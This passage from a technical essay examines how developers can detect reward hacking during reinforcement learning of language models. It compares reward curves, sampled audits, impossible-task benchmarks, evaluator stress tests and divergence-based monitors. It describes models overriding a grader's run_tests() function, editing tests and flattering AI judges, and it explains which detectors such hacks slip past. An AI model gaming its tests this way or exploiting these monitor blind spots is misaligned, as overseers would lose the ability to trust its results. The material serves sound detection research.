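The second premise concerns a single pair of runs. Over many runs, a detector may still do better than guessing, and how much better depends on how many hacking runs have rewards that match those of honest runs. Suppose 30% of hacking runs reach scores that honest work cannot, and the rewards of the other 70% have the same distribution as those of honest runs. A detector that flags only the first group has a recall of 30% and no false positives. To raise its recall to 65%, it has to flag half of the second group, and therefore half of the honest runs too. The best possible AUROC is 0.65.

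### When an honest run can match a hacking run

With pass/fail rewards, it is easy to construct an honest policy whose rewards look the same as a hacking policy's. In the earlier example, a hack raised the success rate to 95% on easy prompts and 55% on hard ones. An honest policy with the same success rate on every prompt at every step would match the hacking policy in every reward statistic, even in a log that records the prompt and environment of each reward.

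But the honest twin has to be a run that could happen. Some tasks have no honest solution, and some scores, such as the impossible runtimes discussed earlier, are beyond any honest solution. A task may also have an honest solution that the model could not learn in the time the reward took to rise.

A hack can also earn a reward value that no other behavior earns. In another environment, Wong and colleagues had the model answer patients' medical questions, and added a leading question that suggested a diagnosis. An answer consistent with a doctor's reference answer earned 1, a wrong answer that agreed with the patient's suggestion earned 0.5, and any other answer earned 0. Suppose 40% of the answers earn 1 and 30% earn 0.5. The mean reward is 0.55, the same as for a policy that gets 55% of its answers right and earns 0 for the rest. The individual rewards distinguish the two policies, because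 only the first policy ever earns 0.5.

Even here, the rewards don't reveal all of the flattery. Half of the leading questions suggested a correct diagnosis, and a model that agreed with those just to please the patient earned the full reward of 1. The researchers also designed this grader to give flattery partial credit. A grader that mistook flattering answers for correct ones would give both the same reward, so the two could not be told apart by reward alone.

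### Why the growth curves have the same shape

Whether an honest run could rise as fast as a hacking run depends on how behaviours spread during training. Take a policy that chooses between two behaviours in each episode, its usual approach and a new one. The usual approach earns r₀ on average and the new one earns r₁, so the gap is Δ = r₁ − r₀. If h is the probability of the new behaviour, the policy's average reward is

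J = r₀ + hΔ

If the new behaviour is a hack, h is the hack rate, but the new behaviour could also be a better algorithm. A language model computes a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Let z be the policy's preference for the new behaviour, which is the difference between the two scores:

h = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A preference of 0 gives the new behaviour a probability of 50%, and a preference of −4.6 gives it 1%. If z increases slightly, h increases by h(1 − h) times as much. The simplest training method, called policy gradient, changes z in proportion to the effect on the average reward, so in each step

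change in z = η × h(1 − h)Δ

where η is the learning rate. When h is close to zero, the policy rarely tries the new behaviour and so learns little about it. The preference grows fastest when the two behaviours are equally common, and slows down again as the old one disappears.

The formula includes the reward gap but not whether a solution is honest. A correct algorithm and a line of code that overwrites the tests will spread along the same curve if they start out equally rare and pass equally often. So, at least in this simple model, honest learning can also produce the pattern described in the second premise.

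GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If each behaviour always earns the same reward, the standard deviation is Δ√(h(1 − h)), so

change in z = η × √(h(1 − h))

The size of the gap has cancelled out, so the result depends only on which behaviour earns more. This version assumes that groups are large enough to contain both behaviours in their true proportions. With groups of 16 and h at 0.1%, about 98% of groups don't contain the new behaviour, and the policy learns nothing about it from them. For such rare behaviours, the average change in z is about η × √15 × h, which is again proportional to h.

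To compare the three cases, we start the new behaviour at 0.1% and choose the learning rate so that it reaches 10% after 450 steps.

| Update | Steps from 0.1% to 10% | Steps from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Without normalisation | 450 | 12 |
| Normalised, very large groups | 450 | 83 |
| Normalised, groups of 16 | 450 | 20 |

In all three cases, the reward hardly changes for hundreds of steps and then rises quickly. The model predicts this pattern for any higher-reward behaviour that starts out rare, whether it is a hack or a legitimate discovery.

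Real policies have far more than two behaviours, and what they learn on one prompt affects what they do on others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) accounts for this in analysing language models trained with checkable rewards. It finds that an attempt's probability changes in proportion to its current probability multiplied by a term that depends on the advantages of related attempts. The paper compares this to the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Some evidence also supports the two-behaviour model as a description of honest learning. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* finds that the success rates of different reasoning patterns stay fairly stable during training, and that language models improve mainly by using the successful patterns more often.

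### Measuring which traits spread

Biologists also use the Price equation, which relates the change in a trait to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, the reward takes the place of reproductive success. If each episode either has the trait or lacks it, the trait's covariance with the reward is h(1 − h)Δ, the same expression as above.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the Price equation by training a small policy with GRPO. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the experiments varied how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with that quality. Traits that correlated positively with the reward became more common, those that correlated negatively became rarer, and the Price equation closely matched both changes. Because the reward function was the same in every setting, even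 a developer who knows it exactly can't predict from it alone which traits will spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for describing the training pressures that make traits more or less common, and tests it on several training pipelines and models. The framework is meant to let researchers measure why traits spread, rather than argue about it qualitatively, and to help developers find and address the pressures that favour misaligned traits.

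A developer who wants to study hacking this way has to know how often the policy hacks, but can't learn that from the reward log. In the two-behaviour model, the log contains only the average, r₀ + hΔ. If the average rises by 0.2, the hack rate may have risen by 25 percentage points with a gap of 0.8, or the usual approach may have improved by 0.2 with no hacking. Someone has to look at the episodes, or train a classifier to do so, to find out which happened.

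*PRICE-RL*, a method for designing biological sequences, uses the Price equation to check for reward hacking in each round. It splits each update into selection, which changes how often the policy produces existing variants, and transmission, which moves the policy towards new ones. The share due to selection is the warning signal, and calculating it requires the updates as well as the rewards. This share still doesn't distinguish hacking from real improvement, because making a rare hack more common and making a rare correct solution more common both count as selection.

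### An honest jump and a hacked jump

Two experiments with small Qwen3 models show how similar the reward curves from honest learning and reward hacking can be. In the first, Sun and colleagues observed a sudden jump in reward as the model learned to solve the task honestly. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tapes they carry. Sun and colleagues turned the puzzles into programming problems with a new syntax, so the model could not have seen solutions before. In the family of puzzles they used for the experiment, the program has to accept every tape that contains a certain sequence of colours.

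Training on partial credit alone stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs passing every test. The long plateau and the jump came after the researchers switched to pass/fail rewards.

The jump caused by hacking comes from the third environment that Wong and colleagues built, which uses medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. A program earns 3 points for passing all the tests, plus 0.5 for being valid code. The prompt includes the name of the function that the grader will call, `run_tests()`. If the model's program defines a function with that name, it replaces the grader's version, so the model can write tests that always pass. Nobody told the model that it could do this. A successful hack earns 3.5 points, the same as a correct solution.

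In an earlier version of this environment, 0.09% of the untrained model's answers tried to replace the tests. Hacking rose sharply after about 80 to 100 training steps. At the end of training (step 200), about 79% of answers to test problems were hacks, and another 14% were correct but also replaced the tests. With the loophole closed, the hack rate stayed at about zero.

| | Honest jump | Hacked jump |
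|---|---|---|
| Reward | Pass/fail, after a warm-up on partial credit | Pass/fail, plus a small reward for valid code |
| Episodes per prompt | 16 | 16 |
| Honest success before the jump | Under 1% | About 35% |
| Steps before the jump | About 450 | About 80 to 100 in the earlier version |
| Result | Nearly 100% correct | Mostly hacks |

A developer who expected hacks to arrive suddenly and honest skills to develop gradually would have found the honest run more suspicious, because it started lower and ended with almost perfect scores. The hacking run included a period of ordinary progress, in which the model went from solving about 20% of the problems to about 35% by the time hacking broke out.

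The step counts aren't directly comparable. Sun and colleagues used 768 episodes per step and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Wong and colleagues used 256 episodes per step and a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵, but they trained only a small set of added weights, which usually calls for a higher learning rate. These differences could easily explain why the hack took less time to appear.

Even with the same settings, hacking doesn't always appear at the same time, or at all. Wong and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems. They counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers, or if the success rate fell below half the original model's. All ten runs on the standard, hard problems ended in hacking. On an easier set, where the starting success rate was 49%, only six runs did, and hacking started about 70 steps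 later on average. Extending those runs from 400 to 800 steps made little difference.

With only ten runs per set, the difference between six and ten could be due to chance (a standard exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09). The evidence for the delay is stronger, with a p-value below 0.001. The two-behaviour model also predicts a delay. If honest attempts succeed with probability q, a rare hack that always passes has an advantage of about √((1 − q)/q). This is 2.0 when q is 20% and 1.0 when q is 49%, so the hack should initially spread about half as fast on the easier problems. Wong and colleagues likewise suggest that more correct answers hold back hacking. The model doesn't explain why four runs never hacked, but perhaps honest success rose quickly enough to shrink the hack's advantage before the policy had tried the hack often.

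### Plateaus and jumps without shortcuts

Learning without reward hacking can produce smooth or abrupt reward curves, depending on the mix of problems. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows this mathematically for a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network receives a starting state and a list of L operations and must find the final state, like tracking a deck of cards through L shuffles. It can already carry out single operations, so it only has to learn to apply them in the right order. It receives a reward only if its answer is correct.

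The training problems have several different lengths, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, from shortest to longest. The shape of the reward curve depends on the ratio between neighbouring lengths:

R = L₍ₖ₊₁₎ / Lₖ

If R stays below a fixed limit, the reward rises smoothly, because learning one length gives the network enough skill to start succeeding at the next. If R is very large, the reward stops rising for a long time after the network learns one length, then jumps when it learns the next. If the network trains only on problems beyond a critical length, it hardly learns at first, because the training signal is exponentially weak.

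The size of the gaps in difficulty between problems affects how steadily a network learns. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it solves 59% of 5-step problems, 35% of 10-step problems and 0.003% of 100-step problems. It can therefore learn a lot from the 10-step problems while it is still improving on the 5-step ones. But if there are no problems between 5 and 100 steps, it almost never earns a reward on the 100-step problems until its accuracy on single steps is much higher, and by then it has little left to learn from the 5-step ones.

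Huang and colleagues exclude reward hacking from their theorem by assuming that applying the operations in the wrong order, or repeating some of them, almost never leads to the correct final state. A reward is therefore almost always evidence that the network did the task as intended, and the plateaus and jumps come entirely from learning to do it that way.

The result applies to a one-layer network in the limit of a very large number of states, so a developer can't use it to predict how many steps a plateau should last in a real run. But the same pattern appeared in the paper's experiments with models trained to multiply numbers of different lengths. When the training problems included a smooth range of lengths, the models progressed steadily from short to long numbers. When there were large gaps between the lengths, success on the longer numbers stayed near zero for a long time, and either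 jumped later or never rose. So an abrupt jump may only mean that the training problems have a gap in difficulty.

### What a developer already knows

A defender of reward monitoring can accept that an honest run could produce the same rewards as a hacking run and still argue that this matters little. The developer knows something about the model, how hard the tasks are and how fast similar models have learned, and that knowledge can make an honest explanation unlikely.

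Bayes' rule shows how much prior knowledge can help. Suppose a developer initially thinks a run has a 10% chance of containing hacking, then sees a reward curve that is 20 times as likely with hacking as without it. The probability of hacking rises to 69%. If the curve is equally likely either way, the probability stays at 10%. The indistinguishability argument applies to this second case, and prior knowledge helps to the extent that it makes the two likelihoods differ.

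In the LeetCode experiment, a developer could probably have recognized the hacking from prior knowledge. The researchers chose problems that require many different algorithms and that the model did not reliably solve. The model was solving about 35% of them by the time hacking began. If nearly all of its programs then passed within a few dozen steps, an experienced developer would have good reason to suspect a loophole.

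The same reasoning fails for the legitimate jump. The original model had never solved those puzzles, and hundreds of steps of training had barely helped. According to Sun and colleagues, some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only improves how a model uses skills it already has. A developer who held that view would have been confident that the jump to nearly 100% was a hack. A rule that flags any jump to near-perfect scores on tasks the model used to fail would flag both runs, so its recall and false positive rate on this pair would both be 100%.

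A more careful rule could account for how many separate skills the tasks require. The puzzles all belonged to one family, and a single strategy could solve them. No single algorithm solves hundreds of varied LeetCode problems, so a jump across all of them is much more suspicious. This rule gets both cases right, but a rule that fits two cases is easy to find after seeing the results. The rule would also raise a false alarm when a policy learns something that helps with every problem, such as the correct output format or how to finish within the length limit.

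Huang and colleagues' result suggests looking at the order in which the model improves on problems. If the problems increase smoothly in difficulty, a model that is learning honestly should solve the easy ones first and the hard ones later, so a simultaneous jump in reward at all levels of difficulty would be unexpected. To use this check, the developer has to know that the difficulty increases smoothly for this particular model, and people can easily misjudge which problems are hard for a model.

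Expectations about learning speed are even less reliable, because the length of a plateau depends on how rare the new behaviour was at the start. In the earlier calculation for groups of 16, a behaviour with a starting probability of 0.1% took 450 steps to reach 10%. With the same learning rate, it would take about 150 steps from 0.3% and over 4,000 from 0.01%. If a developer reads 1,000 answers from the untrained model and doesn't find the behaviour, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 0.3%. The plateau could therefore be almost any length, whether the model is going to discover a hack or an honest solution.

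Repeating a training run shows what reward to expect better than general experience does. The ten runs on the easier LeetCode problems used the same model, problems and grader, but only six ended in hacking. Since hacks earned full marks, those six should have ended with much higher rewards than the other four, and a developer who noticed the split could have compared answers from the two groups. A split doesn't prove hacking, because the model may also find a legitimate way to earn more reward in only some of the runs, and repeating a large training run is extremely expensive. Repetition wouldn't have helped on the harder problems, because the model learned to hack in all ten runs, leaving no run without hacking for comparison.

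## Comparing the reward with a second signal

If an honest run and a hacking run produce the same rewards, a developer has to measure something else to tell them apart. The second measurement could be the true reward of a few episodes, the score on a task with no honest solution, the grader's score for an altered answer, or the behaviour of a policy the developer already trusts. All of these take more work or compute than reading logged rewards, and some can still give false positives during honest learning.

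### Auditing a sample of episodes

A developer can measure the true reward on a random sample of episodes, by expert review or hidden tests, and compare it with the logged rewards. Wang and colleagues call the difference between the true and the proxy reward of an output the proxy gap. They subtract the proxy reward from the true one. Subtracting the other way round gives a number that rises with hacking:

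gap = mean proxy reward − mean true reward

Suppose a developer audits 100 episodes with pass/fail rewards. The grader passed 50 of them, but only 42 are correct, so the gap is 0.08. The 95% confidence interval for the share of episodes wrongly passed runs from about 3.5% to 15%. An audit of this size can detect a common hack but can't measure its rate precisely. If 1% of episodes are hacks, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none.

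Checking only the episodes that passed would halve the work in this example without missing any rewarded hack. It would also reveal wrong passes that the averages can hide. If the grader had rejected 8 correct answers as well as accepting 8 wrong ones, the gap between the two means would be zero. A developer should therefore count wrong passes separately from wrong failures.

A wrong pass can be an honest mistake rather than a deliberate exploit. EleutherAI logged the gap between a flawed grader and a secure one while training models on its programming problems. The gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the wrong passes were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed grader's tests didn't catch. Counting these as hacks produces false positives. But training reinforces a buggy program that passes as strongly as a correct one, so the gap is worth fixing either way.

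If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing 100 episodes takes about 17 hours. Hidden tests take much less time to run, but someone has to write them, and they can miss the same hacks as the original tests. The gap is zero for any hack that both graders miss.

### Why a high correlation does not rule out hacking

A developer can also use the audited episodes to check whether those with a higher proxy reward have a higher true reward. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation:

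ρ = covariance(proxy, true) / (σ_proxy × σ_true)

The Pearson correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if the points lie exactly on a falling line.

An early systematic test showed that a positive correlation between proxy and true rewards gives little reassurance. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies weighted the right goals incorrectly, some replaced one measure with another, and one measured only part of the road network. The simulators could calculate the true reward, so the researchers could compare it with the proxy for every policy they trained.

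The experiments mainly varied the size of the policy's neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the policies became more capable, sharply in four of them. In one traffic task, cars have to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward favoured short commutes, but the proxy was average speed. Small policies let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger policies stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the more numerous highway cars moving fast but left those on the ramp stuck.

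Pan and colleagues calculated correlations between the proxy and true rewards from 30 episodes at two points in training, very early and when the proxy reward was highest. The correlation was usually lower at the later point but still strongly positive, even where hacking occurred. Only the merging task with speed as the proxy had a negative correlation, and it showed the most hacking. The most strongly correlated pairs showed no hacking, so the correlation was still somewhat informative. With 30 episodes, though, a measured correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.90 if the rewards are normally distributed.

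One reason for the weak connection is that correlation ignores averages. It compares episodes of one policy with each other, so it can miss hacking, which is a difference between policies. Suppose three episodes early in training have proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards that are also 1, 2 and 3. Later, the proxy rewards are 7, 8 and 9 and the true rewards are −3, −2 and −1. The correlation is exactly 1 both times, although the mean true reward has fallen from 2 to −2.

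Pass/fail rewards have a similar problem. Suppose 40% of episodes pass legitimately, 10% pass by a hack and 50% fail. If the second signal passes only the legitimate 40%, its correlation with the reward is 0.82, even though a fifth of the rewarded episodes are hacks.

The correlation can also fall without any hacking. Suppose a flawed test wrongly passes 1% of episodes throughout training. When the success rate is 50%, the correlation is 0.98. When the policy has nearly mastered the task and 99% of episodes pass, it is 0.70. The correlation falls because true success varies much less between episodes, even though the grader's errors are no more common. The gap between the two mean rewards is 0.01 in both cases, which makes it the better statistic here.

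In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) instead tracked the correlation over time. They trained language models to write summaries that a fixed AI judge would prefer, and compared the judge's scores with human ratings at ten checkpoints. The correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 with GPT-4 as the judge, and from 0.79 to 0.58 with Llama-3-70B. Their detector raises an alarm when the drop is more than two standard deviations above its average during a calibration phase. It did so at checkpoint 4 for GPT-4 and checkpoint 3 for Llama-3-70B. Across all their experiments, alarms came a median of three checkpoints before human raters began to prefer the competing answers. However, the published protocol uses the first five checkpoints for calibration and raises no alarms during them, which is hard to reconcile with alarms at checkpoints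 3 and 4.

Two of the detectors in the suite by Shihab and colleagues also compare the proxy with the true reward. One tracks the ratio between them, and the other flags an episode when their correlation over 50 time steps falls more than 0.5 below the expected level. Both need the true reward throughout an episode, which is available in a simulator but seldom to developers of language models. The ratio also becomes very large whenever the true reward is close to zero, even if the policy is performing badly without hacking the reward.

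Akter and colleagues report that the ratio detector missed a simulated recommendation system's drift towards clickbait, which human experts recognised as manipulation. The correlation had only fallen to 0.76, and the divergence in the ratio was 0.24, below the threshold of 0.30. The researchers also examined 50 false alarms, of which 18% came from agents that played badly without exploiting anything.

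### Tasks whose honest score is known

Audits are much easier if the developer already knows how high an honest policy can score. The clearest case is a programming problem whose tests contradict its instructions, because passing the tests is then evidence of a hack.

If the hack rate on such problems is h, the probability of seeing no hacks in n independent episodes is (1 − h)ⁿ. With 300 episodes, this probability is about 5% when h is 1%, so if none of them pass, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the hack rate is below about 1%. Rarer hacks are easy to miss, since at a rate of 0.1% the chance of seeing none is 74%. Running 300 extra episodes every 20 steps would add about 2% to the sampling in a run with 768 episodes per step.

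The episodes also have to come from many different problems. If a developer runs 20 problems 15 times each, and the policy always behaves the same way on a given problem, the 300 episodes contain only 20 independent observations. The upper limit is then 14% instead of 1%.

Several recent experiments use ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of programming problems with deliberately faulty tests. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) covers 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Each agent received a problem with one wrong expected value in its tests. The agents were told not to bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Without these instructions, an agent might reasonably treat the tests as the real specification. An honest agent either solved the problem and failed the faulty test, or stopped and reported it. A cheating agent made the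 faulty test pass, for example by returning the test's wrong expected value.

A developer who looked only at the reward would miss attempted hacks that failed. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports 600 episodes on 20 small Python tasks, each with a test that contradicted the specification. The researchers counted an episode as cheating if the agent edited the test file, even if it gained nothing. They also restored the original tests and checked whether the final program passed the contradictory one, which would suggest that the agent had written a special case for it.

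Making faulty tests is harder than it seems. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which used ImpossibleBench to test models after reinforcement learning, dropped 54 of 348 tasks in one set and 66 of 348 in another because the altered test files wouldn't compile, crashed when loaded or lacked a file they needed. Such tasks tend to look like honest failures and make a policy's hack rate look lower than it is. If 19% of 300 episodes come from broken tasks, only about 243 count, and the upper limit on the hack rate rises from 1.0% to 1.2%.

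For other tasks, the honest score is known but isn't zero. *BAITBENCH* (2026) includes a classification task in which the data contain no information about the labels, so honest predictions can do no better than chance. On a test set of 200 yes/no labels, an honest agent would average 50%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. A score of 60% would be 2.8 standard deviations above that average. This is suspicious in a single episode, but about two of 768 honest episodes would reach it by luck.

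AI judges classified 16.3% of the final submissions on this task as hacks, compared with 57.1% over all *BAITBENCH* tasks. But agents often read the test labels and used them to choose between models. The judges were told not to count this as hacking if the submission didn't make use of the leak and still scored near chance on held-out data. A near-chance score therefore doesn't rule out that an agent read the labels without benefiting from them.

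Hack rates on impossible tasks may also be unrepresentative. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty, with planted loopholes in every game. Hack rates rose with difficulty for most models and games. Impossible tasks are the extreme of difficulty because honest effort never succeeds, so a 20% hack rate on them doesn't mean the policy cheats in 20% of ordinary episodes.

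*Breaking Bad* (2026) supports the same caution. It measures a pattern in a model's internal activity that tracks how badly a task is going. In 85% of cheating episodes, the pattern was stronger in the three turns before the hack than ten to twenty turns earlier. This rise separated cheating from honest episodes with an AUROC of 0.77. But 73% of honest episodes also reached the level at which others had cheated, so repeated failure seems to make cheating more likely without making it inevitable.

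The opposite error, in which a policy that hacks its reward looks clean, is more worrying for a developer. A policy that flatters an AI judge may never touch a faulty test, so a clean result on impossible programming problems doesn't show whether a policy flatters the judge. The wording of the prompt can also make a policy look cleaner than it is. *It's Just a Small Weapon* used the benchmark's strictest prompt, which tells the model to report contradictory tests and leave them alone, while its training environments had their own prompts. To estimate behaviour in training, a developer should give the impossible tasks the same prompt and grader as the ordinary ones.

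These episodes also have to be excluded from the training updates, because an attempt can pass an impossible task only by hacking, and GRPO could then reinforce the hack.

EleutherAI has proposed a related method that includes "canaries", problems that are easy to hack, in an evaluation set. EleutherAI still treats their value for monitoring as an open question. Canaries can have honest solutions, so a secure grader has to check whether a pass was a hack. A policy might also find a difficult exploit in training that none of the easy canaries contains.

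### Evaluator Stress Tests

When a true reward is unavailable and honest solutions exist, a developer can change an answer slightly and see how the score reacts. If a language model wins points for bullet points and headings, rewriting its answer as plain paragraphs should lower the score, though the information is the same. Akter and colleagues call this an Evaluator Stress Test. For each answer, they do the following:

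1. Make five versions with a different format but the same content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullets or removing headings, and keep the length within 5%.
2. Make five versions with the same format but reworded or condensed content.
3. Check with other language models that each version still means the same as the original.
4. Score all ten versions with the judge and calculate the average drop in score for each kind of change, Δ_format and Δ_content.

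The test then calculates the share of the total drop that comes from format:

G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε)

Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the original answer scores 0.80, the reformatted versions average 0.65 and the reworded ones average 0.75. The drops are 0.15 and 0.05, so G is 0.75. This is above the usual threshold of 0.6, so the test flags the answer.

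Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1, but this is guaranteed only if neither drop is negative. In one of their examples of format exploitation, reformatting lowers the score by 0.31 and rewording raises it by 0.12, so G is 0.31/(0.31 − 0.12), or about 1.6. The test still flags this answer, but if reformatting had lowered the score by only 0.10, G would have been −5 and the test would have missed it.

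The ratio can be misleading even when no values are negative. The reworded versions have to keep the original meaning, so a good judge should score them nearly the same as the original. If rewording an excellent answer doesn't lower its score and reformatting lowers it by 0.02, G is close to 1, even though format accounts for only 0.02 of the score. A developer could avoid this false alarm by ignoring small values of Δ_format.

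The researchers also prove a guarantee. If G exceeds a threshold τ, the judge's score is too high by at least

τ/(1 − τ) × Δ_content − δ

where δ, the allowance for changes in meaning, can be as large as 0.15. There is a further deduction for errors in checking the versions. With τ = 0.6 the multiplier is 1.5, so at the largest δ the bound stays at or below zero unless Δ_content is more than 0.1. In their example of format exploitation, Δ_content is negative, so the guarantee is empty in the kind of case the test is meant to catch.

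The measured results are more encouraging. The test caught 76.4% of the hacks that depended on format. Its false positive rate was 3.2% when answers had legitimately improved, but 18.3% when the reformatted versions failed the check on meaning. The experiments covered four writing tasks, two sizes of Llama 3 model, two training methods and two AI judges, and human raters labelled 1,200 instances.

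The stress test mostly misses hacks that still work after reformatting. The researchers collected 150 examples each of confident false claims, flattering agreement and invented citations. The stress test caught 11% to 18% of them, because an invented citation looks equally convincing in a paragraph or a list. Tracking the correlation between reward and human ratings caught 67% to 71%, but only 48% of the format hacks. The two methods therefore work better together, but using both requires continued human ratings.

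For games and simulated robots, the paper reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. The earlier paper by Shihab and colleagues reports the same figures for a suite of six detectors, none of which uses perturbations, so the figures aren't evidence that stress tests work in those environments.

A developer can also apply the idea to pass/fail rewards if they know what to perturb. In the LeetCode environment that Wong and colleagues built, a hack worked by redefining the function that the grader would call. Rerunning the same program with a grader that calls a function of a different name would remove the reward from a hack but not from a correct program. But a developer who knows the loophole this precisely can usually close it.

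Stress tests need ten extra judge scores per answer. Akter and colleagues report a total overhead of 2.1% of training time, plus about 25 minutes of human checking in a run with ten checkpoints. The overhead depends on how many answers the developer samples.

### Distance from a trusted policy

A developer can also compare the policy's behaviour with that of a policy people have already checked. Developers who penalise the KL divergence from the starting model already make such a comparison, so monitoring the divergence takes almost no extra work.

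Pan and colleagues tested the general approach with a benchmark called POLYNOMALY. For each of five tasks, they provided a set of policies to classify and a trusted policy whose true reward was acceptable but not outstanding. One researcher labelled each policy in the set as acceptable or problematic based on its true reward, and they excluded the ambiguous ones. A detector had to distinguish the acceptable policies from the problematic ones without access to the true reward.

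Their detectors let the unknown policy act, and at regular intervals compare its action probabilities P with the probabilities Q that the trusted policy would have in the same situation. One measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both with their average M:

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The other is the Hellinger distance, which the paper defines as

H = ½ Σ (√P − √Q)²

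with an integral in place of the sum for continuous actions. Suppose a car can only brake or accelerate. The trusted policy brakes with a probability of 10% and the unknown policy with a probability of 90%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.37, out of a maximum of 0.69, and the Hellinger distance is 0.40, out of a maximum of 1. Each detector then summarises these distances over an episode by their mean or their range, the difference between the largest and the smallest.

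| Task and flaw in the proxy | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon, AUROC | Mean Hellinger, AUROC | Range of Hellinger, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging traffic, part of the road | 9 of 16 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging traffic, wrong measure | 7 of 23 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
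| COVID response, missing political cost | 6 of 13 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Every detector scored below 0.60 on at least one task, and the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence did worse than guessing on the COVID task. The range did much better there, perhaps because the problematic policies behaved unusually on only a few days. The larger COVID policy the researchers examined imposed restrictions earlier than a smaller one, and averaging over a whole outbreak would dilute that difference. But a developer would have to know in advance whether to use the mean or the range.

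The samples are also tiny. With 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, there are only 21 pairs to compare, so an AUROC of 0.81 means the detector ordered 17 of them correctly. The paper also reports the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at the best possible threshold. All three detectors reached 0.824 on this task, the same score as a detector that flagged every policy, which would have 70% precision and 100% recall.

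More recently, Akter and colleagues used a policy trained to imitate expert demonstrations as the trusted policy. In their reinforcement learning experiments, flagging every episode with a KL divergence above 2.0 from this policy gave a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 71.2%. The method requires expert demonstrations, and the threshold would need adjusting for any other kind of task.

All these distances measure how unusual a policy's behaviour is, and honest learning also changes behaviour. Suppose the starting model uses a certain approach with probability q and the trained policy uses it with probability h, while everything else stays the same. The KL divergence is then

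KL = h log(h/q) + (1 − h) log((1 − h)/(1 − q))

If an approach goes from being used in 0.1% of episodes to 50%, the divergence is 2.8, whether the approach is a correct algorithm or a way to overwrite the tests.

The total divergence over all prompts can also miss a hack that occurs in only one environment. If that environment supplies 4 of the 48 prompts in each step, the hack adds only 2.8 × 4/48, or 0.23, to the average divergence per episode. If legitimate learning has already raised that average to 5, the hack increases it by less than 5%, which normal fluctuations could easily hide. Dividing by the number of tokens shrinks the signal further if the hack depends on one decision in a long answer. A heavy-tailed proxy reward can also grow without limit while the divergence stays close to zero.

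Separate totals for each environment make a narrow hack easier to see. In this example, the divergence in the affected environment would rise by 2.8. A developer could also look for single decisions that changed unusually sharply, but a long answer contains thousands of decisions, and some of them will change a lot through learning that isn't reward hacking.

### Outliers in a reward model's latent space

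The same good answer can be worded in many ways, so a distance based on the probability of each word picks up a lot of harmless variation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead measures distance in a reward model's latent representation, the list of numbers the model converts an answer into before scoring it. The paper's reward model, InfoRM, learns to keep the information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest.

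The developer first collects answers from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of their latent representations. For a new answer with representation s, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

D² is the squared distance between an answer and the average, with the distance in each direction measured in standard deviations. For example, suppose two uncorrelated dimensions have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer that differs from the average by 2 in only the first dimension has a D² of 4. One that differs by 0.5 in only the second has a D² of 25, because answers vary much less in that direction.

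If the original answers follow a d-dimensional normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. This gives each answer a p-value, the probability that an ordinary answer would be at least as far from the average. In the two-dimensional example, the p-values are 0.14 and about 4 in a million. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of answers with a p-value below 0.01. If the distribution of answers hasn't changed, MOP should be about 1%, or roughly 8 answers in a batch of 768.

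Real representations aren't exactly normally distributed, so Miao and colleagues filter out samples that fall outside a high-probability region. If the filter removes unusual but legitimate answers from the baseline, the covariance matrix will be too small, and more than 1% of ordinary answers will look like outliers. A developer can check for this by calculating MOP on a fresh set of answers from the original model.

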